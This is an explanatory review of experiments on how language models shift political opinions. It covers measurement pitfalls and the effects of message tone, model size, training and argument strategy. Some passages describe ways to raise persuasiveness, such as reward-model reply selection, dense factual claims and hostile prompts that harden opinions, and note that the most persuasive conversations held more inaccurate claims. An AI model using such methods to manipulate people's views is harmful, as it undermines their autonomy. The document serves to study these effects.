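Ceiling effects can make a message look weak and can also distort comparisons between groups. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support but only 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The AI may have been particularly good at persuading sceptics, or both kinds of persuader may have pushed supporters toward the top of the scale, where there was little room for one to beat the other. Hackenburg and colleagues note that limited room may be part of the explanation.

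A rough check is to divide the change in a person's rating by the distance between their starting point and the top of the scale. Someone who goes from 40 to 52 has covered a fifth of the distance to 100, and so has someone who goes from 80 to 84, though the first change is three times as large in points. Neither measure is obviously correct, so a claim that sceptics are easier to persuade should hold under both. Researchers can also make the top of the scale harder to reach by asking more demanding questions, such as whether a person would give up money or time for the cause.

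Floor effects are easy to overlook when a message argues against a policy and the researchers code every answer so that higher scores mean more agreement with the model's side. A person who already rates the policy 3 out of 100 then appears near the top of the scale.

Many studies highlight the effect among initial opponents, which partly avoids the ceiling effect. This figure is legitimate if the researchers also restrict the control group to initial opponents, so that regression to the mean affects both groups, but it describes only part of the audience. If half the participants in the 707-issue project had been opponents, its averages of 15.2 points for opponents and 9.4 overall would mean that the other half moved by an average of 3.6 points.

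Opinion changes are also hard to compare between opponents of different positions. In a November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 moved opponents of the liberal policies by 21 percentage points and supporters by only 12 in the other direction. The model may argue better for liberal positions, or the people who heard those arguments may have been easier to move. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because each person heard the case for the side they had opposed, so the two cases reached different people.

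### People who drop out

Randomly assigned groups stay comparable only if the same kinds of people finish in each. If an irritating chatbot drives away the people who most stubbornly disagree with it, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group would have.

Dropout was low in the 707-issue project, between 1.7% and 3.5% depending on the stage, but it varied between conditions. In the first study, 10.6% of people assigned to the smallest model left without giving a final answer, compared with 3.1% of controls. In the second, the figures were 4.9% for GPT-4.5 and 1.5% for controls. If the extra 3.4% who left the GPT-4.5 condition would have ended 40 points below everyone else, their absence would inflate the effect by about 1.4 points. Dropout at this level cannot explain an effect of 10 points, but it could explain a one-point difference between two models.

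Hackenburg and colleagues checked their results by filling in each missing final answer with the person's opening answer, which assumes that no one who left had shifted their opinion. Their main findings barely changed. This check is sensible, but it doesn't test the worst case, because some of those people may have moved away from the model's position before they left.

The 2026 experiments used a stricter check called Lee bounds. If 97% of one group finishes but only 95% of the other, the researcher removes enough people from the first group to match the completion rates, once by deleting its highest scorers and once by deleting its lowest, and calculates the effect each time. The true effect for people who would have finished in either group should lie between the two results. This assumes that assignment to one group rather than the other doesn't make some people more likely to finish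 and others less likely. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched persuadees gave no final answer, and in the first two studies the rate differed between conditions. The AI's lead over human persuaders stayed above zero at both bounds.

Participants in the 707-issue project could end the conversation after two exchanges without leaving the study. They still collected their fee and answered the final questions as usual. Excluding them because they barely heard the argument could bias the comparison with the control group. The people who keep talking to a persuasive chatbot may be the ones who find it convincing, and researchers cannot identify their exact counterparts among controls who chatted about dogs.

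### Testing many things at once

With a 5% significance threshold, a researcher who tests 20 effects that don't exist should expect one false positive on average. The chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. Persuasion studies allow many tests, because researchers can analyze the same data separately for each model, policy, prompt and political group.

Preregistration helps because it shows which comparisons the researchers planned. Hackenburg and colleagues did not adjust the planned comparisons in their 2026 experiments for the number of tests. That seems reasonable for the main comparisons between AI and humans, most of which were far from the threshold for significance. When they tested whether the AI's lead varied with 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant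 results. Only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue remained significant after this correction.

The number of tests also matters when interpreting apparent exceptions. Out of 318 separate estimates for individual human persuaders, three were significantly above the AI at the 5% level. About 16 such results would be expected by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, so these three are not evidence that any individual was more persuasive than the AI.

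### The stimulus-response objection

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, communication scholars Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that these experiments are too narrow because they treat persuasion as something that happens inside one person after exposure to one stimulus. Scholars in their field have criticised that model for decades, because people interpret a message according to who they think is speaking and what they think the speaker wants.

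Wardle and colleagues argue that conversations with a chatbot make the problem worse. A leaflet is the same for every reader, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the participant types, and the researcher writes only a short prompt. Their main example is DebunkBot, which Costello and colleagues built to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A single paragraph of instructions led to about 1.4 million words of chatbot text. Wardle and colleagues ask whether the treatment was the prompt, the model, or the exchange that the model and the participant produced together. They say that a randomised trial is supposed to control its variables, but here researchers cannot control the intervention itself.

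Differences between conversations do not undermine the causal estimate, because researchers can randomly assign people to a particular model and prompt, and the average effect of that assignment is well defined. Trials of psychotherapy work the same way. Wardle and colleagues accept that trials are good at establishing causes and would keep them for detecting whether an effect exists.

The objection is much stronger as a warning about what we can infer from the average. Participants help write the treatment, so an effect measured among talkative paid volunteers may not carry over to people who type three words at a time. The average is also little help in explaining why anyone's opinion changed. One person may see the chatbot as an expert and another as a corporate mouthpiece, and they may respond to identical text in opposite ways. Researchers can find part of the explanation by randomly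 varying the prompt, as the 707-issue project did with its eight strategies, or by measuring beforehand what people believe about AI. Wardle and colleagues recommend both, along with close reading of the transcripts.

The DebunkBot conversations include reactions that an opinion scale would miss. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as gullible for trusting official sources. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." If that person gave the same rating before and after, the experiment would record no change, even if the conversation had left them more hostile to the next chatbot or more attached to the theory than the scale could show. A participant's rating also leaves out what they later tell friends who never used the chatbot.

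## Messages at different intensities and their effects

A prompt can tell a model which side to argue and how strongly. The strength of a message, or its intensity, can mean four things. Forcefulness is how firmly the author argues for the position, and hedges and concessions reduce it. Emotional charge is how much the wording appeals to feelings such as fear, pity or pride. Hostility is how much the message attacks people who disagree. Extremity is how far the position lies from current policy or from what most people want.

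The table shows three invented messages in favour of a congestion charge.

| Version | Message | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A £5 weekday charge for driving into the city centre may be worth trying. It would probably cut traffic, and the money could pay for more buses. Some drivers might struggle to afford it. | The author hedges ("may", "probably", "could") and leaves the objection unanswered. |
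| Firm | The council should charge drivers £5 to enter the city centre on weekdays. It will cut traffic, and the money will pay for more buses. Drivers who can't afford it will have a better bus to catch. | The hedges disappear, and the author answers the objection. |
| Hostile | The council should charge drivers £5 to enter the city centre on weekdays. It will cut traffic, and the money will pay for more buses. Anyone who whines about the cost is too selfish to care who else is stuck in the jam. | An insult replaces the answer to the objection. |

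The firm version is more forceful than the mild one but hardly more emotional. The hostile version is also more emotional, because it is hard to insult people in neutral language. A message can be emotional without being hostile, though. The firm one, for example, could describe a nurse who gets home an hour late from every night shift because her bus is stuck in traffic. All three versions are equally extreme, since they all propose £5. A polite, hesitant message in favour of banning private cars altogether would be more extreme. The three messages also give the same two reasons for the charge, which matters because the number of factual claims has its own effects.

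Experiments have tested how a message's forcefulness and hostility affect people's opinions. The evidence on emotional charge comes mainly from people judging which of two texts was more convincing, and the evidence on extremity is even more limited.

### Forcefulness

Aldahoul and colleagues tested forcefulness directly by comparing natural conversations with conversations in which the model argued an assigned side. The 1,523 participants each considered one proposal on each of four topics, which produced 6,072 usable answers. For each topic, a computer randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions. In four, the participant talked to a model that leaned either conservative or liberal on that topic and that either had or had not been instructed to argue that side. In the fifth, a different model presented both sides. In the sixth, the participant had no conversation.

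Participants did not tell the model their opinion before the conversation, which made it harder for the model to simply agree with them. After three minutes, they chose "support" or "oppose".

The table shows how each condition changed the odds that a participant took the conservative side, compared with participants who had a balanced conversation or no conversation. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and successful persuasion by a liberal model gives a ratio below 1.

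| Condition | Odds ratio for the conservative side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning model, natural conversation | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Liberal-leaning model, natural conversation | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |
| Conservative-leaning model, told to argue | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
| Liberal-leaning model, told to argue | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

The experiment's main results compare people who talked to models on opposite sides. For natural conversations, the ratio between the two groups is 0.97 / 0.99, or 0.98, which is no detectable effect. For models with the instruction, it is 2.16 / 0.65, or about 3.3. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the researchers' estimate of what the instruction added, 3.36, apart from rounding and small differences in the fitted equations.

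An odds ratio of 3.36 is larger than the effect of any single conversation because it compares people who heard opposite sides. If someone would otherwise be equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, a model arguing the conservative side raises their chance of taking that side from 50% to 68%, and a model arguing the liberal side lowers it to 39%. These are shifts of 18 and 11 points, while the gap between the two outcomes is 29 points.

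Aldahoul and colleagues convert the 3.36 into an average of 10.6 percentage points, but what this number describes is less clear. Their definition of the comparison implies that it is the gap between people who heard opposite sides, which would mean that a single conversation moved opinion by about half as much. But they also report that 60% of the conversations with an instruction ended on the model's side, compared with 50% of the natural ones, which suggests that 10 points is the effect of arguing one side. The odds ratios for the separate conditions don't have this ambiguity.

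The lack of an effect in natural conversations is informative because the estimate is fairly precise. The researchers had decided beforehand that the smallest effect worth detecting was an odds ratio of 1.25 for each side, or about 1.56 between opposite sides. The upper end of the confidence interval for natural conversations was 1.17. They had planned for up to 2,000 participants but stopped at about 1,500, following a preregistered rule, because more data had almost no chance of revealing an effect. The experiment does not rule out a ratio of 1.17 between opposite sides, which would mean a shift of about 2 points in each direction for people with evenly balanced views, roughly what one campaign advertisement achieves.

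The researchers also report an average of 3.5 points across all conversations with a leaning model. This average combines a clear effect in one kind of conversation with no detectable effect in the other, so it doesn't represent either. It also depends on how many people they assigned to each condition, and they deliberately assigned more to natural conversations.

Aldahoul and colleagues found that models instructed to steer people persuaded them, while natural conversations, without that instruction, had the same result as no conversation. They write that persuasion rises with the strength of steering, but the experiment compared only one level of steering with none. It therefore cannot show whether a stronger instruction would persuade people more, make no difference or backfire. The researchers describe the instruction they used as gentle. Testing how persuasion changes with the strength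 of steering would require at least one stronger prompt, given to the same models on the same proposals.

The effect of arguing may also depend on the audience. On average across all the conversations, people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party than when it argued for their party. The researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite, so they treat this as a result that needs retesting.

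### Opinions that moved without an instruction to persuade

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found that a model can change opinions without being told to persuade, or even being assigned a position. Of their 616 British participants, 452 spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. All 616 rated whether feminism had "not gone far enough" (0) or "gone too far" (10) at the start and end of the study.

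For one group, the system prompt only gave the topic and instructed the model to keep its replies short and the conversation going. For two other groups, it added that the model supported one of the two positions and should maintain its stance "if tenable". No prompt instructed the model to change anyone's mind. The other 164 participants formed the control group and recorded a short statement of their own views instead of talking to the model.

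Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model that supported "not far enough" moved 0.96 points toward that position, and those who talked to the model with no assigned stance moved 0.37 points the same way. People who talked to the model that supported "too far" moved 0.38 points in the other direction. On a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts would be about 10, 4 and 4 points.

The last of these results conflicts less with Aldahoul and colleagues' findings than it appears to. A shift of 0.37 is about 0.14 of a standard deviation. If opinion on a yes/no question were evenly split, a shift of that size would change about 5 or 6 answers in 100, which is an odds ratio of around 0.8. This is only just outside Aldahoul and colleagues' interval for natural conversations with liberal-leaning models, which starts at 0.82. Several differences between the two experiments could easily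 account for the remaining gap.

One difference is time, since ten minutes of conversation gives a model's leaning more opportunity to show than three. The voice study also used an 11-point scale and an opening rating, both of which make small shifts easier to detect than a single choice between "support" and "oppose".

The choice of model and topic probably matters as well. In a separate part of their paper, Aldahoul and colleagues had 41 models answer questions from an American election survey, and GPT-4o was among the most liberal. Their persuasion experiment averaged over many models and eight policy proposals, so a strong leaning in one model on one topic would have had little effect on the average. The voice study tested a single model on a single question, and that model may lean unusually strongly on that question.

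The results may also reflect social pressure, since people who have just talked about feminism with a cheerful voice may feel that approval is the acceptable answer. Frantzi and colleagues say they cannot fully separate their results from this pressure. A private, typed conversation about taxes would produce less of it.

Dropout and an apparent shift in the control group call for caution about the voice study's smaller effects. Of the 870 people who passed the opening attention check, 616 remained in the final analysis. Many of the others had technical trouble. Dropout did not differ significantly between conditions, but the difference was close to significant (p = 0.064). The reported averages also imply that the controls drifted about 0.2 points toward "not far enough" after recording their views. If so, about half of the 0.38-point effect in the "too far" group came from the absence of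 that drift, and the group's own average rose by only about 0.2 points.

A natural conversation with a chatbot usually has little immediate effect on political opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this general question because they tested more people, models and topics. But the voice study is a good reason not to assume the effect is zero for every model and topic.

### The same prompt, argued with different force

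The voice study also shows that using the same prompt does not ensure equally forceful arguments. The prompts for the two assigned positions differed only in the position itself, yet GPT-4o argued much more directly for "not far enough" than for "too far".

Frantzi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label the rhetorical techniques in all 452 transcripts. Its labels agreed with a researcher's about 92% of the time on 19 transcripts that they had set aside. The persuading model introduced new evidence in 98% of the conversations in which it supported "not far enough" and in 88% of those in which it supported "too far". It used cautious language in 89% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two conditions. It also dodged an argument by changing the subject in 55% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 21% to 27% in the other two conditions.

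The largest difference was in how often the model engaged with the reasons of people who disagreed with it. It did so with 83% of them when it supported "not far enough", but only 25% when it supported "too far".

The researchers suggest that the "too far" position conflicted with tendencies from the model's training, so the model kept the conversation pleasant and avoided the argument. They also acknowledge the simpler possibility that there are fewer widely accepted arguments for that position, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Participants did not seem to notice the difference in effect. They rated the conversations as about equally persuasive in every condition, although the measured shifts differed by more than a factor of two.

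Researchers who compare the two sides of an issue should therefore check the transcripts before they conclude that one side has the better case or the more persuadable audience, because the difference may come from how hard the model tried. The difference doesn't always favour the liberal side. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, the conservative arguments had the larger effect, with an odds ratio of 2.16 compared with about 1.5 for the liberal ones when both are counted toward the model's side. But the models on the conservative side already leaned that way on the topic, which may have helped them argue it well.

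### Persuasive style and emotional charge

Models can make a text sound more or less persuasive when asked. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, took short passages from sources such as news articles, clickbait posts, election debates and conversations about charity donations. They asked GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Mixtral to rewrite each passage so that it sounded more or less persuasive but stayed about the same length.

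Three judges then compared each original with its rewrite. They chose the text with the more persuasive language and said whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. The researchers converted these answers to a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero because the judges had to choose, and averaged the three scores. The resulting dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, contains 2,697 pairs. The judges' agreement was 0.61, which is reasonable for such a subjective task, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

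The models were better at making passages less persuasive than at making them more persuasive. The judges usually agreed that a rewrite was less persuasive when the researchers had asked for that. Agreement was lower for rewrites meant to be more persuasive, and there was essentially none when the original passages came from a Reddit debating forum. Those passages may already have been so argumentative that the models had little to add, though Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon made the task harder for both models and judges.

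The researchers also trained a scoring model on these judgements and applied it to rewrites of 200 new passages. The scores showed that language models with an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt tended to make already persuasive text less persuasive, even when asked only to paraphrase it. A campaigner who uses a chatbot to tidy up a leaflet may therefore get back a less persuasive one.

Pauli and colleagues define persuasive language as a style of writing that aims to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds, so their scores do not show that anyone changed their mind. A score of 3 means a strong and obvious attempt to persuade, which may itself make readers resist. The scale also combines forcefulness, emotional charge, exaggeration and anything else that makes a text sound persuasive, so it cannot show which of these a model changed.

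Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, isolated the effect of emotion more carefully. They collected 250 pairs of arguments from British and German parliamentary debates, an online debating site, and a set of arguments people had written on subjects such as health and finance. The arguments in each pair supported the same side of the same issue, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one.

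People rated 50 of the rewrites an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the original content. A score of 4 meant the claims were the same and only minor details differed. Other ratings confirmed that the emotional charge had changed in the intended direction.

Chen and Eger asked five people to judge which argument in each pair was more convincing, or whether the two were equal. The judges saw the original pair first, then pairs in which GPT-4o had rewritten one or both arguments. If someone preferred the emotional argument at first but preferred the other one after GPT-4o had toned down the emotion, Chen and Eger counted this as emotion making the argument more convincing. They didn't ask anyone to compare two versions of the same argument directly, because people might have answered according to whether they think emotion ought to matter.

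Changing an argument's emotional charge left the judgement unchanged in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source. In the remaining cases, whether emotion helped or hurt depended on the kind of argument. For the parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debating site, it helped and hurt about equally often. For the written arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. The researchers suggest that these subjects call for factual evidence.

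These percentages could be too high or too low. A choice between "more convincing", "less convincing" and "equal" misses small changes, just as a yes/no question about a policy does, so emotion may have had a small effect in many of the unchanged cases. People also sometimes change their answer for no reason when they judge the same pair twice, which probably explains some of the changes that Chen and Eger counted. These random changes have less effect on the difference between the number of cases where emotion helped and the number where it hurt, because they should go both ways.

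People can judge an argument to be convincing without being convinced by it, as when a lifelong opponent of a policy recognises a good speech in its favour. Chen and Eger also did not separate types of emotion. Pride, fear and anger may have opposite effects, which an average over all of them could hide.

### Hostility

Hostile arguments can strengthen the opinions they attack. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested this on the opinions people care about most, where a backlash seems most likely. Participants named a political issue important to them and stated their position in writing. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 then wrote counterarguments.

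In the first two experiments, participants read single-sentence arguments written in a fairly neutral tone. Some saw only arguments against their view, and others saw a mixture. Their opinions did not harden, and in some conditions became slightly less certain. The next three experiments used whole paragraphs and compared them with a text on an unrelated subject.

The prompt for the civil version specified a "passionate rebuttal" by an author who strongly disagrees. The prompt for the hostile version specified an "emotionally charged" counterargument that attacks what the person said. One participant who supported free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

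| Experiment | Tone | Result compared with an unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (December 2022) | Civil | Agreement with own position fell by 0.51 on a seven-point scale; no change in certainty |
| 4 (October 2023) | Hostile | Willingness to defend the position rose by 0.19 points, and willingness to bear costs for it by 0.18 |
| 5 (October 2023) | Civil | Willingness to defend fell by 0.22 points; no detectable change in willingness to bear costs |
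| 5 (October 2023) | Hostile | No detectable change in willingness to defend; willingness to bear costs rose |

The fall of 0.51 in Experiment 3, equivalent to about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, is striking because these were the issues most important to participants. It also shows that a message can be forceful, even passionate, without provoking a backlash.

The rows for Experiments 3 and 4 are not directly comparable, because Velez and Liu changed both the tone and the questions between them. They changed the questions because 71% of participants in Experiment 1 had given the highest possible rating for certainty before reading anything, so most ratings could not rise even if opinions hardened. The new questions asked whether people would defend their position in situations such as a public interview, and whether they would make personal sacrifices to support it. Fewer people gave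 the highest ratings on these questions.

Experiment 5 is the better comparison because it randomly assigned 1,922 people to a civil argument, a hostile argument or an unrelated text and asked all of them the same questions. Its results only partly support the main conclusion. Only the civil argument made people less willing to defend their view. The hostile argument made people more willing to make sacrifices for their view, as in Experiment 4, but this time it did not make them more willing to defend it. The hardening is probably real, but it is small and may depend on the question asked.

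The hostile paragraphs also contained more moralising and emotional language than the civil ones, so the experiments do not fully isolate the effect of hostility. Emotional language seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, since a passionate but civil rebuttal weakened opinions. A cleaner test would compare insults with equally emotional language that doesn't attack anyone.

*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025), a study from Copenhagen and London, used a milder form of hostility and found no effect on opinions. People in the United States and Britain responded to counterarguments written by a language model. According to King's College London's *The key to better online debate*, participants wrote a social media post about the issue that mattered most to them and then saw a counterargument to it.

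According to The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm*, the experiment used GPT-4 and ran in July and August 2023 with 3,303 participants. The counterarguments varied in whether they relied on evidence or emotion, had a respectful or sarcastic tone, expressed willingness or refusal to compromise, and came from someone with a party affiliation.

The main outcome was the quality of participants' written replies. A high-quality reply gave reasons and avoided toxic language and partisan attacks. A respectful tone raised the share of such replies by 9 percentage points, evidence raised it by 6, and willingness to compromise raised it by 5. Combining all the favourable features raised the share from 24% to 47%. Party affiliation made little difference. Participants also became more open to other viewpoints, but Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found no evidence that participants' political attitudes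 changed.

This result does not necessarily conflict with Velez and Liu's findings. Sarcasm is much milder than telling people that their beliefs are absurd, and may not provoke a backlash. Ordinary questions about agreement can also miss a backlash among people who already agree as strongly as the scale allows. Velez and Liu detected hardening only after designing questions that avoided this problem.

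The Copenhagen study also shows that replies are a poor measure of whether a message persuaded someone. A person can reply thoughtfully to a respectful message without changing their opinion. Someone may also reply rudely and reconsider later, but neither study followed people long enough to see whether this happens.

The evidence favours a firm but civil message over a hostile one for winning over opponents. But a campaign that wanted to deepen a conflict might settle for making each side more willing to fight for its position. Velez and Liu produced messages that did this with only a short change to the prompt. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how people respond to tone than of how well current models can argue.

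### Extremity

The experiments on forcefulness and hostility changed how a model argued while keeping its position fixed. Testing extremity requires varying how far the position goes while keeping the arguments equally firm and polite. Velez and Liu use "extremity" to mean a reader's willingness to make sacrifices after reading a message, not a feature of the message.

Pauli and colleagues came closest to varying extremity. They gave LLaMA3 a system prompt describing it as a centre-right, right-wing or extreme right-wing politician and asked it to paraphrase the same passages in each role. The paraphrases used more persuasive language the more extreme the politician was. A neutral request to paraphrase made the text less persuasive on average only with the centre-right prompt.

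This result is about style, because the model was restating passages that someone else had written and the prompt mainly changed the wording, not the policy. A scoring model rated the restated passages, and nobody measured whether they changed readers' opinions. The result does suggest a practical difficulty for studies of extremity, because a model given a more extreme role may also write more forcefully or emotionally. Researchers would have to check the texts for this and correct it, for example by having people rate the tone without knowing which position the model had been given.

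Measuring the effect of extremity is also harder than measuring the effect of tone. Suppose one group reads an argument for a £5 congestion charge and another reads an argument for a complete ban on private cars. Researchers could compare each group with controls who rate the same policy, but support for the charge might start at 50 out of 100 and support for the ban at 10, so support could rise by at most 50 points in the first group and 90 in the second.

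The results would be more informative if every group, including the controls, rated both policies. An argument for a ban might persuade almost nobody to support one, yet make a £5 charge seem moderate. It might also reduce support for the charge by making people suspicious of anyone who wants to restrict driving. Asking only about the ban would miss both effects.

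## Which models, instructions and formats persuade most

Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot can use a larger model, train it further, give it information about its audience or tell it what kind of argument to make. Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 707-issue project, published in *Science* in December 2025, to measure how much each choice increases persuasiveness. Each participant talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

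The researchers independently randomised the model, the strategy in its instructions and whether it received information about the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each choice separately. The first of three studies compared 13 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o, and collected conversations to use as training data. The second tested ways of training a model to persuade. The third used only commercial models: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and two versions of GPT-4o.

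The table shows the main results in points on the 0–100 agreement scale.

| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of equal size | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same selection (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
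| Instruction to supply facts instead of a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |

### Model size

The project measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. For the open models, this is about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so its compute was 6 × 0.5 billion × 2.4 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. Grok 3's estimated compute is about 64,000 times larger, but estimates for commercial models are rough because the companies don't publish the figures.

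The researchers fitted a straight line to the persuasive effect and the logarithm of compute:

effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), whatever the starting level. The largest model is 4.8 tenfold increases above the smallest, which adds up to about 7.6 points.

The best evidence that size itself matters comes from the open models. The researchers trained them all for conversation in the same way, on 100,000 example dialogues, and found a gain of 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, the gain was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That result is compatible with no benefit from size and with a benefit as large as the one among the open models.

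The two versions of GPT-4o show why the commercial models are hard to compare by size. OpenAI released one in August 2024 and the other in March 2025, and the researchers assumed equal training compute for both. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer GPT-4o also moved opinion more than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did (11.8 points, compared with 10.5 and 9.1), although those two models are probably much larger. This shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but OpenAI's methods are private, so the result can't show which kind of post-training made the difference.

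### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, more persuasive. One has 8 billion parameters and the other has 405 billion.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. This did not detectably make the model more persuasive. One possible reason is that some of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so the model had little to learn from them.

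The other method was the reply selection described earlier, which uses a second model called a reward model. Reply selection raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

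That conclusion needs qualification, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. They also needed tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which are expensive to collect. Copying the method without a commercial model would require training an open reward model, and the researchers did not test how well one would work.

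### Information about the participant

Tailoring arguments to individuals with personal data, a common worry about these models, increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The project tested three methods, and none added more than one point. The simplest included the participant's opening rating and written explanation of it in the prompt. The other two used that information, along with nine further items such as age, education and party, in fine-tuning or in the reward model.

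This comparison probably understates the value of tailoring in general, because a model without the personal data could still respond to what the participant said. If someone said they opposed a policy because of its cost, the model could talk about cost. The experiment measured how much personal data adds to a conversation, and it seems to add little. More revealing data, such as years of private messages, might add more.

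### Eight strategies

Each model also received one of eight instructions about how to persuade:

- **Basic:** be as persuasive as possible, with no further guidance.
- **Information:** present many facts and pieces of evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
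- **Moral reframing:** connect the policy to the person's own moral values.
- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament.
- **Mega:** choose freely among all of the above.

The information strategy moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next best strategy moved opinion 1.4 points more than the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing moved it less than the basic instruction did.

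The deep canvassing result is surprising, because human canvassers have used the technique to change attitudes durably. But a model that spends half of a nine-minute chat asking questions has less time to argue. The participants had also just explained their opinions in writing, so being asked about them again may have had little effect. The ranking shows how well these models carried out each instruction in a short text chat, and it may not apply to the techniques in other settings.

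The information strategy has kept its advantage in changing attitudes in later work. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models try to persuade people in Britain to support and sign real petitions. In the first study, the information strategy raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a collection of 200 randomly generated strategies. In the second study, it was again among the best of eight strategies at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, so the strategies that most change opinions may not be the ones that most change actions.

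### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information strategy works because it leads a model to make more factual claims. They tested this by measuring information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. "Half of renters spend over a third of their income on rent" would count as a claim whether or not it is true, but "everyone deserves a decent home" would not. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

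The researchers then grouped the conversations in each study by strategy, calculated each group's average number of claims and average final opinion, and fitted a line through the results. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

The project's most persuasive conversations roughly fit this pattern. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of language model, strategy, training and personal information should have been most effective. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. They contained 22.1 claims on average, compared with 5.6 in the typical conversation, which moved opinion by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the extra 16.5 claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. A larger share of the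 claims in these conversations was also inaccurate.

These results don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Because the researchers assigned strategies at random, the differences in opinion between strategies are effects of the strategies. But an instruction to supply facts may also make a model write longer replies, sound more confident or ask fewer questions, so the slope of 0.30 measures the effect of a claim only if the strategies influenced opinion in no other way. The line is also based on only eight strategies, and the information strategy strongly influences it because it produced the most claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

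In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders, and that claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the earlier figure. Extra claims may matter less when there are already many.

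The researchers also list three explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may persuade a little. A larger number may raise the chance that one of them suits the listener. Or people may take a long list of facts as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each fact. The practical implications differ: if the second explanation is right, for example, one well-chosen fact could persuade as much as thirty.

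*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly by removing them. In the first study, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. In the ordinary version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference, which suggests that the facts mattered more than whether the model was told to persuade.

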